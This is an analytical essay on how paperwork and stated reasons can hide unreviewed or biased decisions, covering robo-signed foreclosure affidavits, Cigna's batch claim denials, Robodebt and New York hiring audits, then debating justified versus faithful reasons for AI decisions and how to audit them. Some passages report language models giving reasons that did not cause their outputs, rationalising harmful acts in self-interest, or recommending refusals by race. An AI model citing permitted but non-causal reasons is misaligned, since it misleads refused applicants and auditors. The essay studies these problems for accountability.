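After the crash of Nimrod XV230, a military board of inquiry found that leaking fuel had touched a hot-air pipe, The Independent reported. According to the summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The hazard was a design flaw that had been in the aircraft for years, so there had been time to find it, even though hindsight makes any hazard look easier to find.

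### Sworn statements about unread files

In many US states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. It can often win without a trial by filing an *affidavit*, a written statement that the signer swears is true. After the housing crash of 2008, some mortgage companies had employees sign affidavits in bulk, a practice known as *robo-signing*.

Jeffrey Stephan led a signing team at GMAC Mortgage. His affidavits stated that he had personal knowledge of the loan and that the attached documents were true copies. In June 2010, a lawyer for Nicolle Bradbury, a homeowner in Maine, questioned him under oath. Stephan said he signed 8,000 to 10,000 documents a month, which at the higher figure is about one per minute of a full-time job. He did not examine the attached documents, and he did not sign in front of the notary who certified his signature.

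Courts had accepted such affidavits because they met the formal requirements and few borrowers contested them. The judge in Bradbury's case had ruled her liable but withdrew the ruling after her lawyer obtained Stephan's testimony. The affidavit itself would not have revealed the problem, since a signer who had read the file would have sworn to the same words. In *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury* (2011), Maine's highest court called the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice". In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion over foreclosure abuses.

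Many of the underlying debts were real. Bradbury had stopped paying her mortgage. Federal banking regulators examined about 2,800 files for their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011). They found signers who lacked personal knowledge of what they swore to, but the borrowers in those files were seriously behind on their payments. The false part was often the claim that someone had checked. That claim matters most to the few homeowners whose files contain a mistake, because a check would have found it.

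### Denials signed in batches

In 2021, a $350 blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. His health insurer, Cigna, refused to pay for the test. In a letter bearing the signature of one of its medical directors, the company said the test was not "medically necessary".

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna produced such letters. The company kept a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. Software known as PxDx flagged claims for tests or procedures that were not listed for the patient's illness, and doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, including 121,000 by one medical director. Doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

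If that account is right, the letter presented a mismatch between two codes as a doctor's judgment about a patient. The mismatch may have been a sensible reason to refuse many claims. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said it identified claims the company had a right to deny. But a letter that cited the mismatch would have shown van Terheyden what to dispute.

Few people had reason to investigate further. The tests typically cost a few hundred dollars, and Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list, its staff expected about 17,800 more denials a year and savings of $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A former official said the company's lawyers had approved the system.

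Van Terheyden did appeal, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer finally read his medical record and overturned the decision. The appeal corrected one bill, but exposing the practice took internal spreadsheets and interviews with former employees.

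Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screening. In court, it argued that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

A federal judge in California allowed part of one lawsuit to proceed in March 2025. Mondaq's *Federal court refuses to dismiss challenge* explains that the insurance plans required a "medical director" to decide what was medically necessary, and that the judge rejected Cigna's argument that it had discretion to use an algorithm instead. At that stage a judge generally assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

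The same ruling shows how much can depend on a company's own records. Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue the claims about the algorithm. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for those three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely failed to disclose its use of the system, but had no evidence. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California therefore found no genuine dispute that Cigna had not used PxDx to review those three plaintiffs' claims. Cigna's account may well be correct, but the plaintiffs had few ways to test it so early in the case.

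Cigna had given them nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* filed with the same court (2026). The court had set the trial for November 2027.

Appeals are a poor guide to how many denials were wrong. A congressional committee noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which serve mainly older people, appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance. About 80% of those appeals succeeded, as ProPublica later reported. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and these were not PxDx denials, so the 80% figure can't be applied to PxDx patients who paid without appealing.

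### A debt calculated from an average

Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded welfare repayments from many people who owed nothing. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while she is on benefits. Her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation shows $1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had none. Officials used to check such discrepancies by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes years later.

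A letter that described this calculation accurately would have given a faithful reason for a debt that did not exist. The arithmetic was correct, and the tax data could be too, but the fault lay in comparing an average with a fortnightly report. A more candid explanation would not have fixed that, though it would have helped the recipient spot it.

An internal minute from June 2014 set out the robodebt proposal without identifying the law as an obstacle. The Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that a second department received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", but the scheme went ahead. In September 2017, when the lawfulness of averaging was already in question, that department's lawyers sought advice to justify it, according to *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023). The officials needed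 a legal reason for something the government was already doing, much as the US Commerce Department had looked for a reason to add its census question.

Some outside reviewers found the fault in the scheme, but they did not stop it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme survived several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. Those decisions came from the tribunal's first tier, which did not publish its rulings or bind the government in other cases, so the government could accept a loss in one case and keep using averaging in others.

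A court challenge forced the government to concede in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was invalid. The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). In a 2023 preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, wrote that officials had engaged in "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation.

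### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools to obtain an independent *bias audit* every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares groups by *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8. US enforcement agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

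For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it above every other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges whether this applies, so two employers could use the same software and reach different answers. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

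Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but the published ratios may come disproportionately from employers with good results. Several auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a poor result gives potential plaintiffs evidence, while the maximum fine for a violation is $1,500 a day.

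Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios and the second collection was much larger. Gerchick and colleagues also found that some auditors had used randomly generated scores instead of results from real applicants. The rules permit "test data" when there is too little real data, but random scores don't show how the tool treats anyone.

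In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Suppose the example above had included 50 more applicants, all of unknown sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, it would have advanced 40 of 150 women, and their ratio would be 0.53. If it had advanced all 50 women instead, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data and found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. They accept that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. Under the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

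The city's reviewers missed problems visible in the documents. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor. The city agency found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

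The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority.

Stricter enforcement would bring more and better audits, but they would not tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 women and 44 of 100 men with equivalent résumés. The men's rate is 0.88 times the women's, which is above the usual warning level. Yet at least six of those men would have advanced if they had been women, and the audit would not show which men they were or whether their files gave the true reason for rejecting them.

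### Telling the failures apart

| Case | Nobody looked properly | Somebody wrote something false or misleading | The form had the wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | The adviser did not read the reports. | BAE gave the impression that it had finished. | Not the main problem |
| Foreclosures | Signers did not examine the documents. | They swore to knowledge they lacked. | Not the main problem |
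| Cigna (disputed) | Doctors signed without opening files. | Letters presented a code mismatch as a medical judgment. | The software compared codes, not a patient's needs. |
| Robodebt | Staff no longer sought payslips. | Officials concealed the legal problem. | The calculation used average income. |
| New York City | The agency overlooked potential violations. | Researchers could not determine this. | The audit compares groups and sets no minimum. |

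Each of these failures needs a different remedy. If nobody reviewed the evidence, the organization needs to give someone the time and the evidence to do so, because a stricter template will only produce a more detailed record of a review that never happened. If someone deliberately recorded something false, the organization needs an independent source and a penalty. If the form contains the wrong question, more careful staff won't fix it, so somebody has to compare the form with what the decision is supposed to settle.

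Signing without looking also tends to produce a false statement, because a signature implies a review. Stephan swore to a routine sentence about his own knowledge, and that sentence was false even if everything he signed about Bradbury's loan was accurate.

### What AI drafting makes cheaper

AI-drafted reasons most clearly make it easier to hide that nobody reviewed a file. Signing decisions in bulk was already easy, but it left clues. Van Terheyden became suspicious because his letter was vague. A language model with access to his claim could have mentioned his symptoms, the test and the relevant page of Cigna's policy, and worded every patient's letter differently. Detail used to be modest evidence that somebody had spent time on a file, but it no longer is. A model could also supply the explanations missing from most of the platform statements that Brandes sampled, even if nobody reconsidered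 any of the restrictions.

A model does at least process the file, which Cigna's doctors reportedly did not, so it might detect that a test was the only way to diagnose the patient's condition. Whether this helps depends on when the model runs and what its output can change. The invented lender's drafting model runs only after the refusal and cannot reopen the decision, even if it detects a mistake.

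AI drafting makes deliberate falsehoods easier to write, but writing them was seldom the main obstacle. A person who lies in a sworn statement risks punishment and often needs colleagues to cooperate. AI drafting does not remove the risk of punishment, though it may reduce the number of people who know enough to object. It also makes people more likely to sign an untrue text in good faith.

Drafting tools do little to change the consequences of choosing a bad question, since an organization designs a form once and uses it thousands of times. But they can keep a bad question in use longer. When staff must write every answer themselves, some will complain that the form does not fit their cases. If a model completes the form each time, managers may never hear that complaint.

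### When paperwork improves the work

These five cases are in the public record because they went wrong. Nobody has counted the times a safety case led engineers to repair a dangerous part, or the times someone asked to sign an affidavit read the file and stopped a mistaken foreclosure. The five cases show how a bad decision can have complete paperwork, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

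The Nimrod inquiry itself supports good documentation. Haddon-Cave did not recommend abandoning safety cases, and in a December 2009 statement he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Audits can also lead to improvements. One audit criticized the commission that reviews equal employment practices in New York City's agencies. In a follow-up, the New York City Comptroller found that the commission had carried out all three recommendations and reviewed 27 agencies it had previously skipped.

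*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%, when eight hospitals in different countries introduced a short checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had required hospitals to report how often they used a checklist. The hospitals reported very high use, but deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance. Both studies compared results before and after the checklist was introduced, so other changes may have affected them. One plausible explanation for the difference is that the first group of hospitals had trained their teams to use the checklist, while some in Ontario mainly ticked the boxes.

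A field experiment in Gujarat, India, provides stronger evidence about auditors. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors filed far fewer false reports, and the factories they audited polluted less.

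## Whether a good reason is enough

Technicians in Gujarat could expose a false pollution reading by repeating the measurement. Finding out what caused a decision is harder, and some philosophers argue that an auditor should not need to. In their view, a refused loan applicant deserves a good reason for the refusal, whether or not that reason caused it.

### The case against demanding faithfulness

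Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend this position at length in *Justifiability and AI*. They start from the distinction between normative and motivating reasons, which most contemporary philosophers accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. A *normative reason* favours or justifies an action. A *motivating reason* is one that the person takes to favour the action and acts on. They describe a man who gives blood because he suspects he has a disease and knows that the donation service will test for it. That is his motivating reason, but it does not justify donating, because his donation puts other people at risk and his doctor could run the same test. In the invented lender's refusal, the 41% debt ratio is a normative reason, and the postcode deduction is the closest thing the scoring model has to a motivating reason.

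Babic and colleagues object to software that is supposed to explain complicated models. One well-known program, LIME, builds a surrogate for a single case. Like the surrogates in the fairwashing studies, it can match the model on that case and fail on others. The applicant expects to learn how the model reached its decision and gets a rationalization. A justification avoids this problem because it isn't presented as an account of how the model reached its decision.

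They add that people can reasonably trust what they do not understand. Paracetamol has a long record of relieving pain, although researchers do not fully know how it works. Requiring a justification also has benefits. It forces decision-makers to say something that others can challenge, gives society an occasion to reconsider a policy, and shows respect to the person who loses out.

The argument has three premises:

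1. A decision should stand or fall by whether sufficient permitted reasons support it.
2. An auditor can check those reasons without knowing what caused the decision.
3. The causes of people's decisions are hidden too, and people still hold each other to account.

If all three hold, an auditor should ask for a justification of the decision without investigating what caused it. Babic and colleagues compare this auditor to an appeal judge, who reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion even if she suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police.

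### Judging language models on their accounts

*Follow the Norm* treats a model's written reasons as testimony that an auditor can question. The researchers trained models on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, either in their ordinary form or rewritten to favour self-interest. They then gave the models dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that an employer had chosen an unqualified candidate through favouritism. Human coders found that about 85% of the reasons from one model trained on the rewritten rules cited self-interested aims, such as protecting a reputation. Before this training, the same model mostly cited safety rules or moral principles. An auditor who saw only that a model had kept a secret could not have told whether it did so out of professional discretion or self-protection.

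After training, 63.4% of that model's responses on a separate set of test cases were wrong by the original norms but consistent with the rule the model stated, up from 8.3% before. *Follow the Norm* warns that a coherent defence of a harmful act is harder to contest than a muddled one. It also concludes that a model may state a moral rule and then fail to follow it.

In *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that models present results as lawyers and military officers do, by stating the conclusion, then the evidence and analysis that support it, and then the conclusion again. Legal theorists distinguish how someone reaches an answer from how they defend it, and Qian and colleagues ask the model only for the defence. They tested four mid-sized models on 1,618 yes-or-no questions from law, medicine and finance. Average accuracy was 83.9% in this format,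 78.6% when the models reasoned step by step first, and 80.9% when they gave only an answer.

Answering first therefore did not make these models less accurate. The size of the benefit is less certain. When the researchers removed all the instructions about presentation, accuracy on one financial task fell to 35.1%. That is worse than a coin toss, so the scoring program may have missed some of the answers.

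The results also provide little evidence of what caused the models' decisions. Qian and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean three measures, which check for technical terms, phrases such as "based on", and specific details such as numbers. The invented lender's letter would score well if it quoted the applicant's payslips. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a structured justification may make a wrong answer more convincing.

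Babic and colleagues think justification requires moral reasoning by people and should generally not be automated. A sentence that a language model picks from a list of permitted grounds does not meet their standard, even when the ground is good.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is most convincing where a rule fixes the outcome. If a lender must refuse everyone above 40%, an applicant with a correct ratio of 41% should be refused, even if the lender had a bad motive. But the lender in the invented case is allowed to approve people above 40%, so the applicant's ratio shows only that it was allowed to refuse her. Some rules also restrict what a lender can base its decision on. A lender could break a ban on using postcodes even if another ground would have supported the same result, so an auditor cannot establish compliance by checking for such a ground.

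The second premise holds for a single file under a fixed rule, but Babic and colleagues give cases where it fails. They imagine a flu outbreak in which doctors treat the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The policy can still be justified if the white patients are sicker, but it may not be if doctors are missing illness in Black patients. Babic and colleagues accept that the answer depends on what causes the imbalance.

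In another example from Babic and colleagues, white patients hold the first 50 places in a queue for kidneys and Black patients hold the last 50. They consider whether a random draw could justify this order, though they doubt it would be a good way to allocate organs. A draw can justify a result only if it actually took place. Anyone who defends a decision by its procedure is therefore making a claim about what happened, which an auditor has to check.

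The third premise is largely true, as the experiments on choice blindness suggest, but it supports a different conclusion. If people often misreport their reasons, auditors should test those reports more carefully. Wang (2026) makes this reply in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, in a related debate about language models that explain human choices. Psychologists treat people's accounts of their decisions as data that needs checking. A scoring model is also easier to test than a person. The comparison with appeal judges is also limited, because Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would be relevant to an appeal. It would matter because it shows what influenced the judge, however good the written opinion was.

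Wang distinguishes predicting a decision, producing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. A system could do the first two without the third by predicting a choice and then adding a rationale afterward. The invented lender's drafting model adds its sentence to a refusal in much the same way.

Wang counts an account as an explanation only if it identifies a specific cause and passes a test that a mere storyteller would fail. Suppose a model attributes someone's choice of a gamble to a fear of losses. Researchers could change which results count as losses and see whether the choice changes as the account implies. Wang writes about human decisions, but the same standard can apply to a scoring model.

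### What a false cause costs

Suppose the refused applicant believes the lender's letter, pays off a credit card and applies again with a ratio of 39%. The model refuses her again, as the earlier counterfactual test showed it would. The letter gave a permitted ground for the first refusal, but it misled her about whether lowering her ratio would get her approved.

Babic and colleagues say that we ask about people's motives to decide whether to trust them in future, and that machines have no readily discernible motives. But to predict a machine's next decision, we need to know only which facts change its output. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that models' explanations helped people predict what a model would do in altered cases, although the benefit depended on how the researchers altered them. Mayne and colleagues found a similar benefit when other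 models made the predictions. But a reason chosen just because the policy permits it will help with prediction only if it happens to be one of the facts that change the output.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) warns that a developer who relies on an unfaithful explanation of an error may also correct the wrong thing. If the lender's managers read a year of letters about ratios just above 40%, they might raise the limit to 43% and remove the deduction below it, but the applicant would still fail because of her postcode.

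Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish *recourse*, which helps a person get a better decision next time, from *contestability*, which gives a person grounds to demand that an institution revoke a past decision. These usually require different facts. The facts that best support a challenge are often useless as advice because they concern things a person can't change, such as race, rather than things they can, such as debt.

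Huang and Grote describe a rejected job applicant who would have succeeded with one more year of experience, and would also have succeeded if he had been white. The employer could mention only the experience and still be telling the truth. They cite other philosophers who call such self-serving selection "explanation hacking". Huang and Grote think the applicant should be able to contest the decision on the grounds of race even if race was not the main reason.

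### One hundred refusals

Discrimination can be visible only when many files are compared. Suppose the invented lender's officers now decide applications themselves. In one year, 200 people with debt ratios above 40% apply, half from the north of the city and half from the south. The officers refuse everyone above 45%, 30 people from each side. The other 140 are close calls, and the officers refuse 10 of the 70 from the north and 30 of the 70 from the south, bringing the year's refusals to 100.

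Every letter gives the applicant's ratio as the reason. Each figure is correct, and the policy permits refusal on that ground. If the lender approves everyone at or below 40%, the reason even passes a counterfactual test in all 100 files, because each applicant would have received a loan if their ratio had been low enough.

An auditor who reads only the refusals will see 60 from the south and 40 from the north, which might just mean that more people from the south applied. With the approvals as well, the auditor can compare refusal rates. Among the close calls, the officers refused 14% of northern applicants and 43% of southern ones. If both groups had the same chance of refusal, a gap that large would occur less than one time in a thousand.

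This still does not prove that the officers were biased. The policy lets them approve applicants whose files are otherwise strong, and the southern files may have been weaker. Two different versions of the year would produce the same totals and the same wording in every letter:

| Close calls | Refused by even-handed officers | Refused by biased officers |
|---|---|---|
| North, strong file | 0 of 60 | 2 of 50 |
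| North, weak file | 10 of 10 | 8 of 20 |
| South, strong file | 0 of 40 | 14 of 50 |
| South, weak file | 30 of 30 | 16 of 20 |

The even-handed officers approve every strong file and refuse every weak one, so the gap between northern and southern applicants comes from the files. The biased officers refuse southern applicants more often than northern applicants with equally strong files. At the northern rates, they would have refused 10 southern applicants instead of 30. About 20 people therefore lost a loan because of where they live, but nobody could identify them from the letters.

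Research on US mortgages gives some support to both versions. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) found that observable differences in risk explain most of the racial gap in refusals. But *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that minority borrowers have less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white borrowers, even with the same bank and loan officer. It also links automated underwriting to smaller gaps in access.

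Language models could bring the problem back. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, gave several generations of models real mortgage application data and varied the signals of race. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants. The gap was wider for riskier loans, where a lender can most easily find a permitted ground for refusal. Simple changes to the prompt reduced the gap.

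Babic and colleagues would not defend the biased officers. They think a justification must cover how a system distributes benefits and harms, which is a stricter standard than requiring each file to be defensible. But to apply it here, an auditor has to find out whether the officers treated similar files alike or whether an applicant's address affected the outcome. That requires some investigation of causes, although the auditor could do much of it by comparing outcomes, without trusting anyone's stated reasons.

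### Four hard cases

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a test case in which a family applying for US public housing has assets above $100,000 and owns a suitable home. Either fact alone bars the family. A language model given the rules and the application cited only the assets. That reason is true, permitted and sufficient, so the refusal is justified. But if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the home will still bar it.

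This case is also a problem for supporters of faithfulness. A counterfactual test that changed one fact at a time would suggest that neither fact mattered. Two common measures of faithfulness would also give conflicting results. *Sufficiency* measures whether the cited facts alone support the output, and *comprehensiveness* measures whether removing them weakens it. An explanation that cites only the assets scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between such measures has to depend partly on what the explanation is for.

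Arunkumar V tested explanations from 20 language models on refusals with several possible grounds. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully identified at least one real ground, no change to the cited facts would have reversed the refusal. The strongest commercial models cited enough facts to make a reversal possible in 92% to 99% of cases, and asking weaker models to list every applicable rule helped. A complete list would also expose a barred factor that operated alongside a permitted one, even if the applicant would have been refused without it.

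A sound reason may also have played no part in the decision, like the ratio in the invented lender's original refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002) describes a similar gap between having a good reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason. A doctor might have a scan that shows a fracture but diagnose the fracture on a hunch, without looking at the scan. The diagnosis is correct and the scan supports it, but the doctor's hunch about the next patient may be wrong. If the lender had been required to refuse everyone with a ratio above 40%, the applicant would be in the first patient's position, with the right outcome reached in the wrong way. But the policy gave the lender a choice, and she would have received the loan if she had lived at another address.

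In the third case, the process is biased but the record is faithful. The refusal breaks the lender's policy even though the lender correctly records that the applicant lost 45 points for their postcode. Babic and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary algorithm that allocates organs fairly, except that it reduces the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Patients who understood the algorithm perfectly would trust it less. Faithful reasons therefore don't make a decision acceptable, but people still need them, because patients who received only a sound medical reason would go on trusting the algorithm.

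Finally, a reviewer may approve a decision for a different reason from the one in the draft. Suppose the draft cites the ratio as the reason for refusing a loan. The loan officer thinks the ratio is unimportant, but she suspects that the payslips are forged, so she agrees with the refusal and signs. The ratio still justifies the refusal, but the record omits what persuaded the only person who could have stopped it. As a result, the applicant never gets a chance to prove that the payslips are real, and the lender's fraud team never hears that they may be forged.

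Judges who agree with a result but not with the reasoning can write a separate opinion, but reviewers who approve a decision by ticking a sign-off box usually have no room to do so. Huang and Grote leave out decisions with a human reviewer because such decisions are more complicated to contest. The applicant needs to know both how the model reached its recommendation and how the reviewer used it.

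### Which purposes need faithful reasons

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes four functions of an explanation: identifying what influenced an outcome, defending the standards behind it, showing how to correct or review it, and identifying who approved and supervised it. An explanation that serves one function may not serve the others. A refusal letter often explains the decision in a single sentence, which readers may rely on for all four.

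| Purpose | What the reasons need to be |
|---|---|
| Check whether a rule allowed this outcome | Justified |
| Defend the grounds that a policy permits | Justified, with evidence of the policy's effects across cases |
| Find out whether a barred factor played a part | Faithful, even about minor factors |
| Predict how the system will treat the next case | Faithful about the main factors |
| Correct a fault in the system | Faithful about the source of the fault |
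| Advise an applicant what to change | Faithful, and complete about every separate obstacle |
| Hold the person who signed to account | Faithful about why that person approved |

An organization that wants only to justify a decision can write a letter that makes no claim about what caused it. The invented lender's original sentence made such a claim by using "because". The lender could instead write, "The lender's policy permits refusal above 40%, and the applicant's ratio is 41%", which is true whatever effect the postcode had. Babic and colleagues accept that a misleading narrative is a worse justification, which favours the second wording. US credit law would still require the lender to disclose the real principal reasons, and a careful reader would want to know why the lender refused when it could have approved.

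## How to check a record against the decision

A careful reader of the reworded refusal letter would still ask why the lender refused when its policy allowed it to approve. To answer that question, an auditor usually has to run the decision again with something changed, and most files do not contain enough information to do this.

### What the record has to contain

| What to keep | What an auditor can do with it |
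|---|---|
| The complete input, including instructions, documents the system looked up and the order of any candidates | Run the same case again, or a copy with one fact changed |
| The model version and its settings | Confirm that the rerun uses the system that made the decision |
| The model's raw output, and the program that turned it into a decision | Find out whether the program misread the output |
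| The first draft of the reasons and every redraft | See whether the ground changed while the outcome stayed the same |
| The criteria and their weights, with proof that they predate the case | Check whether the weights moved to suit the applicant |
| The reviewer's changes and the time spent | Identify approvals that nobody could have considered |

A version number is useless once nobody can run that version. A lender that hosts its own model can store a copy, but one that rents a model depends on the supplier, which may withdraw the version long before a dispute ends. The lender's contract with the supplier should therefore guarantee access to the version for as long as applicants can sue.

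One of the settings controls how much randomness goes into the output. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, reran 1,264 unaltered questions on openly available models with randomness turned off, and every choice stayed the same. That may not work on a rented model. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used the same setting on five commercial and open models, and two of the services added randomness that they could not control. An auditor should start by rerunning the unaltered case several times, because if the outcome varies when nothing has changed, one different result after a change is very weak evidence that the change caused it.

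Drafts are worth checking because they can reveal a search for reasons. If eleven of the hypothetical lender's twenty draft letters cite the debt ratio and nine cite other permitted grounds, the drafting model had no settled reason it could report.

Committing to hiring criteria in advance removed the discrimination in the police chief experiment, but an auditor can rely on such a commitment only if its date is certain. A copy held outside the department is better proof of the date than a timestamp in the same file. An average review time of 1.2 seconds, as reported at Cigna, is strong evidence that nobody read the files. Longer times are less informative, and ten minutes is weak evidence that somebody read them.

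### Comparing similar cases

The weakest check is to collect cases to which the stated reason applies equally and compare their outcomes, which doesn't require rerunning the decision. Suppose 50 of the lender's applicants last year had ratios between 40% and 42%, and it approved 38 of them. A ratio of 41% then cannot fully explain the 12 refusals, and the auditor can look for what those 12 files have in common.

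This check also works on decisions that people made without a model. But real files differ in many ways at once, so a pattern among the 12 refusals may have an innocent cause. Consistency also does not prove that the reasons are faithful. A model could consistently deduct 45 points from everyone in a postcode while every letter cites the ratio.

### Changing a suspected factor

A counterfactual test of a suspected unstated factor gives better evidence because the two versions of the case differ only in that factor. One rerun is enough for the invented lender's scoring model because the model adds and subtracts fixed points, so changing the postcode always raises the applicant's score from 585 to 630.

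A language model's answers vary by chance, so the auditor needs many pairs of cases. The auditor should also make an irrelevant change of similar size to see how often any edit alters the decision.

A test also covers only the factors someone thought to include. When Arcuschin and colleagues ran their automated search five times on one model's loan decisions, it found an effect of gender in all five runs and of English proficiency in four. So even if one search finds no effect, a second might.

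### How many pairs a test needs

The religion test described earlier had a net effect of 3.7 percentage points and flips in about 14.2% of pairs, which are realistic numbers for planning an audit.

Each pair scores +1 if only the first version wins approval, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if the decisions match. The average score is the net effect, 0.037. The variance of the scores is close to the share of pairs in which the decision flipped, 0.142, so with *n* pairs the standard error of the average is about √(0.142/*n*).

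To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs the effect to be about 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance, which statisticians call *power*). Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2.80² × 0.142 / 0.037² = 7.84 × 0.142 / 0.001369 ≈ 810.

Each pair takes two runs, so the test needs about 1,620 runs. An auditor who tests many factors has to use a stricter significance level for each, which raises the number of runs needed. The table applies the same formula to the smallest and largest effects that Arcuschin and colleagues reported, and assumes the same share of flips throughout.

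| Net effect | Pairs needed to test one factor | Pairs needed per factor when testing twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 points | about 310 | about 590 |
| 3.7 points | about 810 | about 1,550 |
| 1.5 points | about 4,950 | about 9,430 |

Arcuschin and colleagues cut their runs by roughly a third by testing in stages and dropping factors that were unlikely to reach significance. Reducing the model's randomness would also reduce the number of runs needed. If only 5% of pairs flipped, about 290 pairs would be enough to detect the 3.7-point effect. But an auditor who reduces the randomness is no longer testing the system that made the decisions.

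### One contested decision

A regulator can assemble 810 loan applications, but a refused applicant has only her own. If a language model decided her case, she could ask for the model to be rerun many times on her file, with the suspected factor changed in half of the runs.

Suppose the model would approve her 20% of the time as she applied, and 24% of the time with a different religious affiliation. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 1,680 runs of each version. Even then, the result would be weak evidence that religion caused her refusal. The model would refuse the original version 80 times in 100 and the altered version 76 times. If the change never turns an approval into a refusal, religion accounts for only 4 of those 80 refusals, so there is a 95% chance that she would have been refused anyway.

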